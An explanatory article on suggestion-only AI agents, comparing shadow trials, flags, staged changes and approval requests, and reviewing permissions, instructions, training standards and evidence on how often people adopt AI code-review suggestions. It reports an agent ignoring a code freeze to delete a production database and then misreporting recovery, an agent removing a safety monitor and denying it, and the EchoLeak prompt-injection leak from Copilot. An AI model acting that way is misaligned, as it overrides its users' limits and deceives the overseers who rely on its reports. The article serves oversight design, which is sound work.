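# Suggestion-only AI agents: observing without acting, and whether people act on what the agents propose

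## What a suggestion-only agent is, and the argument for building one

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment, such as a web browser, a hospital's record system or a folder of documents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents in roughly these terms and calls the software through which an agent acts "tools". Some tools only fetch information, while others change something outside the agent's conversation with its user, such as a file, a record or somebody else's inbox. Permission to make such changes is called *write access*.

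A *suggestion-only agent* can read but not change the user's files, records or accounts, and it can make suggestions. A suggestion may be anything from a one-line warning to a finished edit that takes effect only when the user clicks to accept it.

Most agents wait for instructions, so people get help only where they already know to ask for it. Some designers try to remove that limit by letting the agent watch what the user does. One example is Coco, the desktop assistant in Shao, Bian and colleagues' *Deep Personalization* (2026). Its Observer Agent continuously takes in screenshots, writes a short note on what the user seems to be doing and why, and decides whether to offer help. If so, it calls a separate Execution Agent to produce the help. A suggestion-only agent can watch the user in the same way, but it must stop after offering help.

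A small charity might keep its budget in a shared spreadsheet, where one cell calculates total spending by adding up rows 2 to 40. The treasurer's colleague enters an insurance bill of £1,800 in row 41 but forgets to extend the formula, so the total shows £46,200 instead of £48,000. An agent that can read the spreadsheet finds the error while the treasurer is working in another tab. How the charity has set up the agent determines what the treasurer then sees and has to do.

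### Four ways to set up the same agent

In *shadow mode*, the agent runs on the live spreadsheet and writes its finding to a log that the treasurer doesn't see. Someone later compares the log with the errors that people found on their own. In the meantime, the budget stays wrong. Shadow mode takes none of the treasurer's attention, but it requires a person to make the comparison and an independent record of the right answer.

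In medicine this is usually called a *silent trial*. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as other names for it in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines the practice as testing a model on new cases in the clinic where it would run, without affecting patients' care or the institution's operations. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one such trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which an AI system read chest X-rays but radiologists and other clinicians could not see its output. The team reviewed the results afterwards and used them to choose settings and prepare safety documents. Hiding the output also removed any risk of *automation bias*, the habit of deferring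 to a machine's answer.

In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) list what a hospital can learn from a silent trial: how accurate the model is on local patients, whether its accuracy differs between patient groups, and how many alerts staff would face. The hospital still cannot learn whether patients fare better once staff see the alerts and act on them. Research teams also run silent trials in widely differing ways, judge the tools by different measures and lack clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which summarises the scoping review.

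With *suggestions and flags*, the agent shows the treasurer what it found, in a note beside the total saying that the formula leaves out row 41. She has to read the note, decide whether it is right (perhaps a separate grant pays for the insurance and the omission is deliberate), and, if it is, fix the formula herself. Unity, which makes software for building video games, offers its assistant in this form as "Ask" mode. In an example from Unity's *Assistant modes*, a developer asks what light intensity would suit a scene. The assistant reads the current settings and recommends new ones, but does not apply them.

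In a *staged change*, the agent prepares the whole edit, so the treasurer only has to check it. The agent shows her a preview with the old formula beside the new one and £46,200 beside £48,000. The spreadsheet changes only if she clicks "apply".

Some agents do a lot of work before they reach that point. Gumbo, an assistant in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), watches the user's screen, generates ideas for useful tasks and does as much of each task as it can in a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions have no outside effect. In the paper's example, a user needs a suit for a wedding in Chicago. Gumbo would search for rental shops and report what it found, but it would not order the suit, because that step is irreversible.

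*Approval requests* come from an agent that does have write access and asks permission for its next action. Suppose the treasurer has told the agent to tidy the whole budget. It asks whether it may edit the total, then whether it may update the quarterly tab, then whether it may email the new figure to the trustees. Each request concerns one step, often before the treasurer can see where the step leads, and work stops until she answers. Because it has write access, this agent is not strictly suggestion-only, but it belongs in the comparison because the person has nearly the same task of answering yes or no to a machine's proposal.

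Users can often decide how many of these prompts they get. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found interfaces that let users write rules for when the agent must ask. Some products let the agent approve its own actions unless such a rule forbids it. Another option is an *automated reviewer*, a second AI system that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place.

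One product can contain several of these arrangements. Besides Ask mode, Unity's assistant has a Plan mode, in which it inspects a project with read-only tools and writes a step-by-step plan. A single approval from the developer then switches the assistant to Agent mode, where it can modify the project to carry out the plan.

### "Ghost mode" and other unsettled labels

"Ghost mode" has no settled meaning. People use it informally for an agent that observes continuously and changes nothing, whether or not it makes suggestions. SiftCoder, an add-on that keeps a searchable memory of a programmer's work with the coding assistant Claude, has a *Ghost mode* for sessions in which the programmer writes all the code. It turns off suggestions and completions but still records which files the programmer read and edited and which tests ran. The developers recommend it for concentrating, for learning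 a new language by making mistakes, and for finding out whether a design choice was really the programmer's own. SiftCoder also has an unrelated "ghost" feature for exploring alternative versions of a program.

"Shadow" is not much more reliable as a label. Freshdesk sells customer-service software with an AI agent that answers email. In Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode*, the agent's drafts appear as private notes that human staff can read and use, so the agent is really making suggestions. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows for software projects, uses "shadow evaluation" for a workflow that makes real changes, but to a disposable target instead of the live project. Anyone comparing products has to find out who sees the agent's output and what the agent can change, because neither is clear from the label.

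### Where the arrangements sit on a scale of autonomy

Engineers were ranking ways to divide work between people and computers long before language models existed. The best-known scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. The scale has ten steps, from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the human. A computer that recommends a course of action is in the lower part of the scale, and one that carries out its choice once the human approves is at step five.

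Feng and colleagues named the five levels of their scale for AI agents after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Suggestions, flags and staged changes belong at level 1, where the user plans and runs the work. The agent may follow along and offer ideas, but it executes none of them without approval.

Agents that request approval are harder to place on the autonomy scale because their level rises as their requests become rarer. An agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, however capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition, describes a level 4 agent as one that plans and works by itself and turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for something consequential.

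At level 5, the user can only read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The level's name, "observer", can be confusing because it refers to a user watching an agent work, while in shadow or ghost mode the agent watches the user work. Shadow mode has no natural place on the scale, since the agent's output plays no part in the user's task.

The same paper distinguishes autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as how far the designer intends the agent to operate without the user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent with fewer tools has less agency. In the paper's example, an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

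The distinction between agency and autonomy explains why withholding a permission restrains an agent differently from adding a permission prompt. Withholding write access reduces the agent's agency. Requiring approval leaves its agency intact but reduces its autonomy, and a user who tires of the prompts can often restore that autonomy by changing a setting. An agent that watches continuously without write access resembles the calculator agent, because nobody supervises it minute by minute, yet it can do little with what it sees except tell the user.

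### When an interruption is worth its cost

An agent that may speak at any moment needs a rule for when to speak. The standard treatment is *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, published in 1999 by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can start something. Horvitz set out twelve principles, several of which concern restraint. A system should allow for its uncertainty about what the user wants, consider the user's attention before offering help, and limit the disruption from a wrong guess, for instance by withdrawing the offer if the user doesn't respond. When unsure, it should prefer to do less but do it correctly.

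The test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz then compared four outcomes, since the user either wants the help or doesn't and the program either acts or holds back. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the help. Let $g$ be the gain from giving help that the user wants, compared with withholding it, and let $\ell$ be the loss from giving help that the user does not want, compared with leaving the user alone. Acting has the higher expected value when $p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell$, that is, when $p$ exceeds the threshold

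$$p^* = \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flag about the budget total brings the treasurer a benefit of 0.6 if she welcomes it and a harm of 0.1 if she doesn't. The agent should speak when the chance that she will welcome the flag is above 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, so an estimate of 30% is enough. If she is finishing a grant application due within the hour, the harm of a needless interruption might rise to 0.4. The threshold then becomes 40%, and the same agent with the same evidence should wait. Horvitz makes the general point that the more deeply a person is focused on another task, the more certain the system should be before it interrupts. But if the user is rushed and wants the help, going without it does more harm, and the threshold falls.

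LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Asking is usually less harmful than acting when the user does not want the service, and less valuable when the user does. LookOut therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

A suggestion-only agent has no upper region, so it only proposes, however confident it becomes. In Horvitz's framework, the user therefore loses something whenever the agent is right, because they have to approve a job that the agent could have simply done. The loss is one click for a single formula, but it may be considerable for a thousand formulas, or for an urgent correction while the treasurer is on holiday. In return, the user avoids the cases in which the agent acts confidently but wrongly. LookOut's manual mode was close to suggestion-only. It could show a red check mark on its icon when it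 would otherwise have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to read the proposed action.

The hard part is estimating the probability, benefit and costs that the rule uses. Horvitz supplied default values, which users could change, and studied timing separately. Users looked at longer messages for longer before they opened the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before making offers on longer messages. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Gumbo's designers had a language model estimate the values for each suggestion. Too many suggestions still got through. The designers attributed this to the rule, which treats each interruption as independent, although a fifth suggestion in a minute is more annoying than the first, so they limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

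Shao and colleagues had Coco learn from users' behaviour when to interrupt. Engaging with an offer counts in favour of the decision to interrupt, and dismissing it counts against. An agent that learned only from these reactions could gradually stop making offers, because that would avoid dismissals. Coco therefore also searches its records for moments when it stayed quiet and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or called for AI help.

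In a week-long study with ten people, this training raised Coco's average F1 score from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines the share of the agent's offers that were appropriate with the share of appropriate moments that it caught, and a perfect score is 1. The improvement is large, but if the two shares were equal, a score of 0.515 would still mean that about half the offers were mistimed and the agent missed about half the appropriate moments. The study was also small and short, so it is better evidence that the training helped than of how much it helped.

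### A permanent limit, or a stage before autonomy

Some teams withhold write access as a probation period. GitHub recommends introducing automated workflows in stages. A workflow first produces only reports, then staged previews, so that maintainers can judge whether its decisions are sensible. If they also need to know whether its changes work in practice, they can let it write to a disposable target before allowing it to write to the live project. Freshdesk likewise presents its private-note arrangement as a way to assess the agent and find gaps in the company's help pages before the agent answers customers directly. The charity could also let its agent fix formulas after a few months of good proposals.

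Other teams argue that keeping an agent suggestion-only can be a long-term choice. Poursoltan and colleagues describe four configurations for AI in hospitals: silent deployment, human review before any action, human review after the action, and automation with rules for passing difficult cases to staff. They stress that a hospital need not pass through these in order, that more automation is not inherently the goal, and that review before action may remain the right long-term choice for many uses. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for people who are trying to build a skill and for high-stakes expert work, where a wrong action has serious consequences and someone has to answer for it. These reasons still apply as the agent improves. A more accurate agent still cannot take legal responsibility for a budget, and a trainee bookkeeper learns little from watching it fix formulas.

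The purpose of human review depends on whether the limit is permanent. If the agent is on probation, the user's acceptances and refusals are evidence about the agent, whereas under a permanent limit the user's judgement is itself the safeguard. In both cases, the user has to judge the proposals well. If the treasurer accepts proposals without reading them, a charity that planned to let its agent act later gets a false record of the agent's accuracy, and a charity that planned to keep the limit has less protection than it believes. Poursoltan and colleagues raise the same difficulty about clinicians who hardly edit an AI's drafts, because the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be looking closely.

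### The argument in five premises

The argument that suggestion-only agents are useful and leave people in control rests on five premises.

1. **The agent can change things only through the user.** No proposal takes effect unless a person applies it, and the agent has no side route to the file. This is partly a matter of technical enforcement.
2. **The user takes up useful proposals.** *Uptake* is the share of proposals that people act on, good or bad. When someone refuses or ignores a proposal that deserved acceptance, that is *under-reliance*.
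3. **The user can tell good proposals from bad.** Accepting a proposal that deserved refusal is *over-reliance*. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses.
4. **Scrutiny lasts over many proposals.** The treasurer must read the two-hundredth preview with roughly the care she gave the second. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests.
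5. **The choice remains the user's own.** The agent informs the decision without in effect making it, whether by its selection of what to mention, its wording or its timing.

Premise 2 concerns benefit, and the other four concern control. An agent can be completely under control and still provide no benefit. Suppose it makes 100 budget proposals in a year, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A careful treasurer applies 72 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Her uptake is 74%, her catch rate is 80%, and her mistakes are 18 cases of under-reliance and 2 of over-reliance. A second treasurer never opens the panel. No wrong change enters the budget, so the result is perfectly safe, but the insurance bill is still missing from the total.

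A third treasurer clicks "apply" on every suggestion, so uptake is 100% and the catch rate is zero. Premise 1 is still literally true, since every change went through a person, but the budget ends the year exactly as it would have if the agent had had write access from the start. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar case, in which an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user before it can earn money by itself poses risks close to those of an agent that needs no approval. Under premise 1, the user has a veto, but whether it stops anything depends on premises 3 and 4.

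These counts provide no evidence about premise 5. The careful treasurer judged the 100 proposals well, but the agent chose which 100 to show her, and a budget may contain errors that the agent never raised. A suggestion can also influence someone who rejects it. SiftCoder's developers give this as one reason to switch suggestions off altogether, saying that even a suggestion a programmer ignores arguably influences the programmer's thinking.

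## How an agent is held to suggestions, and what it can still do

Under premise 1, an agent can change things only through its user. Developers have three ways to bring this about. *Permissions* leave the agent no means of making changes. *Instructions* ask the model not to make changes that it could make. *Trained habits* are tendencies a company gives its model during training, such as reporting a problem before acting on it.

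The charity's treasurer could share the budget with her agent as a read-only file, give the agent full access with a note reading "don't edit anything", or give it full access with no note and trust the model to ask before editing. Usually, the agent would find the missing insurance bill and tell her about it whichever she chose. But if the model loses track of the note, or treats the correction as too obvious to ask about, the read-only file still prevents it from changing the budget.

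### Permissions

Bernstein is a program that runs several AI coding agents at once. Its control loop follows fixed rules and produces a stream of events that is tedious to read, so the developers added an optional observer, documented in Bernstein's *Opt-in LLM watcher*. The observer watches other software instead of a person, but its design is about as strict as a suggestion-only design can be:

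1. Something happens in the control loop. Four kinds of event count: the loop settles on a plan, starts an agent on a task, sees a task finish, or decides what to do with finished work.
2. The loop makes a frozen copy of the event, with its type, the time, an identifier for the run and a cleaned-up set of details. Nothing that happens to the copy can alter the original.
3. The observer receives the copy and nothing else. It has no connection to the control loop, the list of tasks, the mechanism that starts agents or the files on disk.
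4. A language model reads the copy and writes a comment, for example that one task has started four times with the same failure and someone should consider stepping in.
5. The observer returns a list of suggestions. Each has a severity, a reason and a proposed next step. The control loop may log, display or store them, but it never carries them out.

If the model in step 4 concluded that it should cancel a task, it could write that down but would have no means of cancelling it. The restriction therefore depends on programmers rather than on the model's judgement. Whoever writes the code for step 2 must keep live links to the control loop out of the details, and the suggestions remain advice only until someone builds a tool that acts on them. If the model crashes or times out, the observer returns an empty list, so anyone who looks only at the suggestions can't tell a healthy run from a broken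 observer.

GitHub uses a similar separation for agents that will eventually make changes. In June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, in which the maintainers of a software project describe a recurring job, such as sorting incoming bug reports, in ordinary language and an agent does it. The agent runs with minimal read-only permissions, according to GitHub Next's *Safe Output Processing*. It has to file a request to post a comment or open an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks).

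Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a server in an isolated container then writes the request to a file. A separate program, which does have write access, reads the file and checks that the request is well formed, within set limits and on a list of allowed operations. It removes suspicious content before carrying out the request. GitHub's engineers also wanted the agents to have no access to passwords or keys. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), those keys determine what each component can affect outside the system, so the configuration controls which container gets which key.

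One added line of configuration turns on staged mode, in which the workflow runs in full but the system shows a preview of each write instead of making it. According to GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the preview of a new issue includes its title, text, labels and assignees, and the preview of a code change includes the line-by-line differences. Maintainers can also stage one type of output and leave the others live, so that, for example, the workflow previews code changes but posts comments.

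A treasurer who clicks "apply" on a staged change gets the edit she previewed. Under GitHub's recommended routine, maintainers instead read the previews and adjust the agent's instructions until the output looks right, then turn staging off. They have approved the agent's general behaviour, and its next run may produce something nobody has previewed.

The protection is also weaker for operations that maintainers add themselves. GitHub skips its built-in operations when staging is on, but a custom operation, such as sending a Slack message, must include its own check for staging. If the maintainer forgets the check, the message is sent. Bernstein and GitHub therefore make premise 1 true only for the operations that someone has identified and blocked.

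### Instructions

Removing an agent's ability to write can also remove some of its ability to read. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *"brake" toggle to prevent agent from making changes*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a programmer reported starting about one prompt in ten with "DO NOT CHANGE ANY CODE". A reply pointed out that Cursor already had a read-only Ask mode. But the programmer found its text search too weak for large log files and kept returning to Agent mode, which searched them well but could also edit the code. The programmer wanted a switch that would block all changes and leave the command-line reading tools available.

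Such a switch is harder to build than it sounds. The programmer's list of reading tools included `sed` and `find`, but with certain options `sed` can rewrite a file and `find` can delete one. Approving tools by name would therefore let changes through, so the developers would have to make the files themselves read-only while the switch was on. One forum complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does explain why someone might rely on an instruction even when a read-only mode is available.

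The best-known case of an agent breaking its instructions came in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the app's live records. Analytics India Magazine reported that the agent's log recorded a breach of the rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

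The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later said that the data was real but the app was only a demo, and that he lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

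Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post on X on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data, and wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced an automatic separation between the development database, where an agent can experiment, and the production database. At the time of the deletion, according to heise online, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production. Masad also promised better ways to restore data and a "planning/chat-only mode", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. NDTV quotes him as also promising to refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem.

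Replit's main remedy was to remove the agent's route to the live data. Its current documentation lists the development and live databases as running on different infrastructure. With this setup, an agent that ignores a freeze can still ruin the development copy, but it needs another route to the customers' records.

It is less clear why the agent ignored its instructions. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but the language model produced that explanation after the event, and it was also wrong about the backup. The wording of the instruction may also have mattered. A ban on changing code does not literally mention data, although anyone who declares a freeze would expect it to cover the database. Any instruction leaves the model some room for interpretation, but withholding a permission blocks the action however the model interprets its instructions.

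### Trained habits

AI companies try to make that interpretation more reliable through training, and some publish the standards they train towards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's standard for its Claude models, gives first priority to "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". Claude should not resist when a person with proper authority tells it to stop an action, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. The constitution's marks of good professional conduct include staying within the scope of what one was asked and authorised to do, and flagging a course of action that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's final decision.

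An agent could follow all of this and still edit the budget. It can make changes until someone tells it to stop, and the scope of its authority depends on what the user asked for. A treasurer who asks Claude to "sort out the totals" has arguably authorised the edit. The constitution supports a suggestion-only arrangement that the user has set up, but does not itself restrict an agent to suggestions.

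OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. A new principle requires its GPT models to cooperate with authorised people who monitor, correct, pause or shut them down. GPT should raise any disagreement through proper channels where these exist. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new text with the previous version, also reports that GPT needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow.

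The Spec's closest thing to a rule of flagging instead of fixing is a passage about decisions that a user might regret, such as sending an angry email. GPT may raise the point and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The revised Spec also bars GPT from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. In another of the Spec's examples, an agent that normally pays invoices automatically should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed (described in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

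OpenAI ranks the principles in the Spec by who can override them. The rule on side effects used to be at the top level, which no instruction in a conversation can override, but users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). That last requirement is directly relevant to the Replit case, where failing the task would have been much better than what happened. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it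 shows only what the company intends.

Following a user's limits can conflict with understanding their intentions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must increasingly "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". A model with that skill would probably have understood that Lemkin's freeze covered the database. But the same skill gives a model more room to conclude that the user would welcome an edit nobody requested. OpenAI says the model should ask in such cases, which works only if the model recognizes them.

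Both companies concede that training falls short. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

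Trained habits are therefore a poor substitute for withholding a permission, but they cover situations that nobody listed in advance. Making a file read-only prevents the treasurer's agent from editing the total, but it does not limit what the agent types into a search engine or stop it from mentioning one colleague's salary to another.

### Effects without write access

Suppose the treasurer's agent checks whether £1,800 is a normal price for the charity's insurance by searching the web for the charity's name, the insurer and the amount. The search company now has details of the charity's finances, and the treasurer cannot take them back. This happens even though the search changes no files and developers usually class search as a tool that only fetches information.

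Notifications raise a similar difficulty. A pop-up that only the treasurer sees just delivers a suggestion. If the agent posts the same sentence in the trustees' group chat, several people are told that her colleague made a mistake, perhaps before she has checked whether it was one. A margin comment in a shared spreadsheet has the same effect on everyone who opens the file.

GitHub treats outputs of this kind as changes. Its staged mode holds back comments, labels and the assignment of tasks to people, as well as code edits, and its example of a custom operation is a Slack notification. Staged mode also holds back starting another workflow and handing a task to another agent. Otherwise, an agent without write access could get a change made by starting an agent that has it.

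A workable test is whether an output reaches anyone or anything beyond the user before the user has agreed to it. The pop-up passes, but the group message, the margin comment and a web search containing private details all fail. Freshdesk's private notes pass if the staff who read them are the ones who decide what to send to the customer. The test ignores some small effects. For example, each call to a language model costs money, so Bernstein's developers record the cost of every suggestion and let users cap the total.

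Under that test, a leak also counts as a change, and a read-only assistant can leak what it reads. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's emails and documents. The flaw let an outsider make the assistant pass on information from those sources without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed it and said that no customers were affected.

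An assistant that reads both the user's private files and material from strangers, such as incoming email, is vulnerable because a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow. If the assistant can also send information out, even just by loading a web page, a stranger may be able to write text that makes it leak the private files. Removing its permission to edit files does not prevent this. Developers have to limit what the assistant can read, where it can send information, or both.

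GitHub's design gives the agent no keys to reveal, and the checking program limits where its requests can go. A well-formed comment within all the limits may still contain a sentence that should have stayed private. GitHub also offers a security scan of the content, but the scan can only stop a sensitive sentence if it recognises it.

A leak can also happen with the user's approval. Cornelißen describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user who once told GPT that she was pregnant later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. If it did, and she sent it after a quick glance, premise 1 would still hold, because she sent the message herself. OpenAI's principle is that GPT should not use information merely because it is available, and should consider whether what suits a private answer also suits an email or a shared document.

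### What continuous observation exposes

The more an agent observes, the more information it could leak, and *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a useful agent may need to observe. The assistant built for the study watches someone work in Excel and suggests better methods once the task is over. One participant used Find and Replace to change "W" to "Woman" throughout a column, which produced entries such as "Womenomen" that needed another round of replacing. The assistant pointed out the repetition and supplied a formula that would do the job in one step.

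The system takes a screenshot every five seconds and sends the screenshots in batches of about 20 to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that ran on Microsoft's cloud service. The model lists what the user did and records the state of the spreadsheet, including cell values, formulas and column headings. A second step looks for inefficient patterns in that record and produces at most three recommendations.

The model recovered 14 common spreadsheet actions with over 90% accuracy across 25 recorded sessions, and 20 participants preferred its recommendations to those of an assistant they had to prompt. But when Yan and colleagues tried taking an image only every ten seconds, the system often missed brief actions. At one image every five seconds, running such a system for an eight-hour day would send 5,760 images to an outside company's computers. The treasurer's images would show donors' names and colleagues'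 pay without those people's consent.

Some agents try to exclude the most sensitive material. Gumbo, the screen-watching assistant, filters sensitive information from what it has seen before using the rest as context. In their study of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues group this filtering with watch mode in OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent. These agents normally take regular screenshots as they work, but on sensitive pages such as email or banking, they stop taking them and require the user to supervise directly.

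Either approach needs software that recognises sensitive material, and that software can miss private images or flag harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the 5,760 images, or about 115, show something private. A filter that catches 95% of them still lets about 6 through every day. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless images, that adds about 56 false alarms. A false alarm would lose Gumbo some context, while in watch mode it can interrupt the user needlessly. Feng and colleagues identify this trade-off and add that a user who has to watch may still not be paying attention. A filter must also examine private material to recognise it, so it matters whether the filter runs on the user's own computer or elsewhere.

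An agent's memory creates a longer-lasting risk, because a stored note can reappear months later in a different setting. Feng and colleagues recommend that users be able to inspect, correct and delete this memory, which may contain wrong guesses about them as well as private facts. That helps the treasurer with notes about herself but does little for the donors, who will never see the memory. Cornelißen advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of it.

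Bernstein's observer avoids most of these problems because it never sees a screen. It receives four kinds of event, and the sending program cleans the details first. A spreadsheet developer could do something similar by telling an agent only that a total leaves out a row, without giving the names or amounts in that row. Such an agent could have caught the insurance error, but it could have noticed someone struggling with Find and Replace only if the developer had thought to report that too.

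## How often people act on proposals

Premise 2 is that users act on useful proposals. Software development is the best place to test this because many programmers review each other's work in public, so anyone can see what an agent suggested, how people replied and how the code changed afterwards. Clinicians often leave no such record when they follow or ignore an alert.

Published rates of how often people act on AI suggestions range from under 1% to over 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count as acting on a suggestion.

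### What an acceptance rate measures

Suppose several charities use the treasurer's agent, and in one year it posts 1,000 notes on their budgets, each with a proposed edit. The numbers below are invented.

| What happened | Notes | Share of all notes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posted a note | 1,000 | 100% |
| A treasurer saw the note | 600 | 60% |
| A treasurer opened the proposed edit | 300 | 30% |
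| A treasurer applied the edit | 180 | 18% |
| The edit was still in the budget at the end of the year | 150 | 15% |
| The edit corrected a real error | 120 | 12% |
| Nobody would otherwise have found the error | 80 | 8% |

The company selling the agent could truthfully advertise a 60% acceptance rate, because treasurers applied 180 of the 300 edits they opened. Those 180 edits are 18% of all 1,000 notes, which is uptake as defined here. Someone deciding whether the agent is worth its price would care most about the 8%. If treasurers close 750 notes, read or unread, to keep their screens tidy, a study that counts closed notes will report 75%.

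None of these figures settles premise 2, which is about useful proposals. An uptake of 18% might be close to ideal if only 200 of the 1,000 edits deserved acceptance, but if 900 did, the treasurers missed most of the benefit.

### AI suggestions in code review

Before a change is added to a shared software project, other programmers usually review it. On GitHub, the author submits the change as a *pull request*. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises the code until someone with authority merges it into the project or rejects it. AI agents now post review comments too, and in that role they are suggestion-only because the author decides whether to change anything.

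For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Many included replacement text for specific lines, which the code's author could apply directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 replacements that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of the 25,673 that human reviewers suggested.

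The study's test for adoption is strict. The line in question has to change later in the same pull request, the change has to survive further revisions, and the project has to merge the result. The new code must also be closer to the suggestion than to the original. To measure closeness, Zhong and colleagues treat each piece of code as a set of terms and divide the number of terms two pieces share by the number in the larger piece:

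$$s(f_1,f_2)=\frac{|f_1\cap f_2|}{\max(|f_1|,|f_2|)}$$

A suggestion counts as adopted only if $s(\text{new},\text{suggested})$ is greater than $s(\text{new},\text{original})$.

This test can miss some of an agent's influence. Suppose the treasurer's formula contains the terms SUM, B2 and B40, and the agent suggests SUM, B2 and B41. She sees the problem, decides to leave room for later bills, and writes SUM, B2 and B60. Her version shares two of its three terms with the suggestion and the same two with the original. Because it is no closer to the suggestion than to the original, the method records no adoption, even though the agent's note led her to fix the error.

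Developers often do something similar. Zhong and colleagues drew a random sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to, and sorted them by the reason:

- In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code.
- In 24.0%, a developer fixed the problem in a different way.
- In 16.4%, the change was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the problem.
- In 11.2%, a developer reported fixing the problem, but the researchers found no matching change.
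- In 10.2%, the developer preferred another approach or style.

In most of the remaining cases, the developer put the change off.

By the developers' account, 45% of the refusals were justified because the suggestion was wrong or unnecessary. If the same proportions held for every unadopted suggestion, about 38% of all the agents' suggestions would have been wrong or unnecessary, and about 46% would have led to some fix, including fixes that developers only reported. That would support premise 2 much more strongly than an uptake of 16.6% does.

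But the sample covers only suggestions that got a reply, and about 86% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment. Someone who doesn't reply may have considered and rejected the suggestion, or may never have read it. The public record doesn't show which happened, and good suggestions are most likely to be wasted when they go unread.

Developers adopted a smaller share of the agents' suggestions than of human reviewers' suggestions, but the agents made more of them. Agents proposed replacement code in 57% of the conversations they started, compared with 21% for human reviewers. Multiplying the adoption rates by the total number of suggestions gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from agents and 14,500 from people. Developers did not adopt about 73,000 other suggestions from agents and 11,000 from people.

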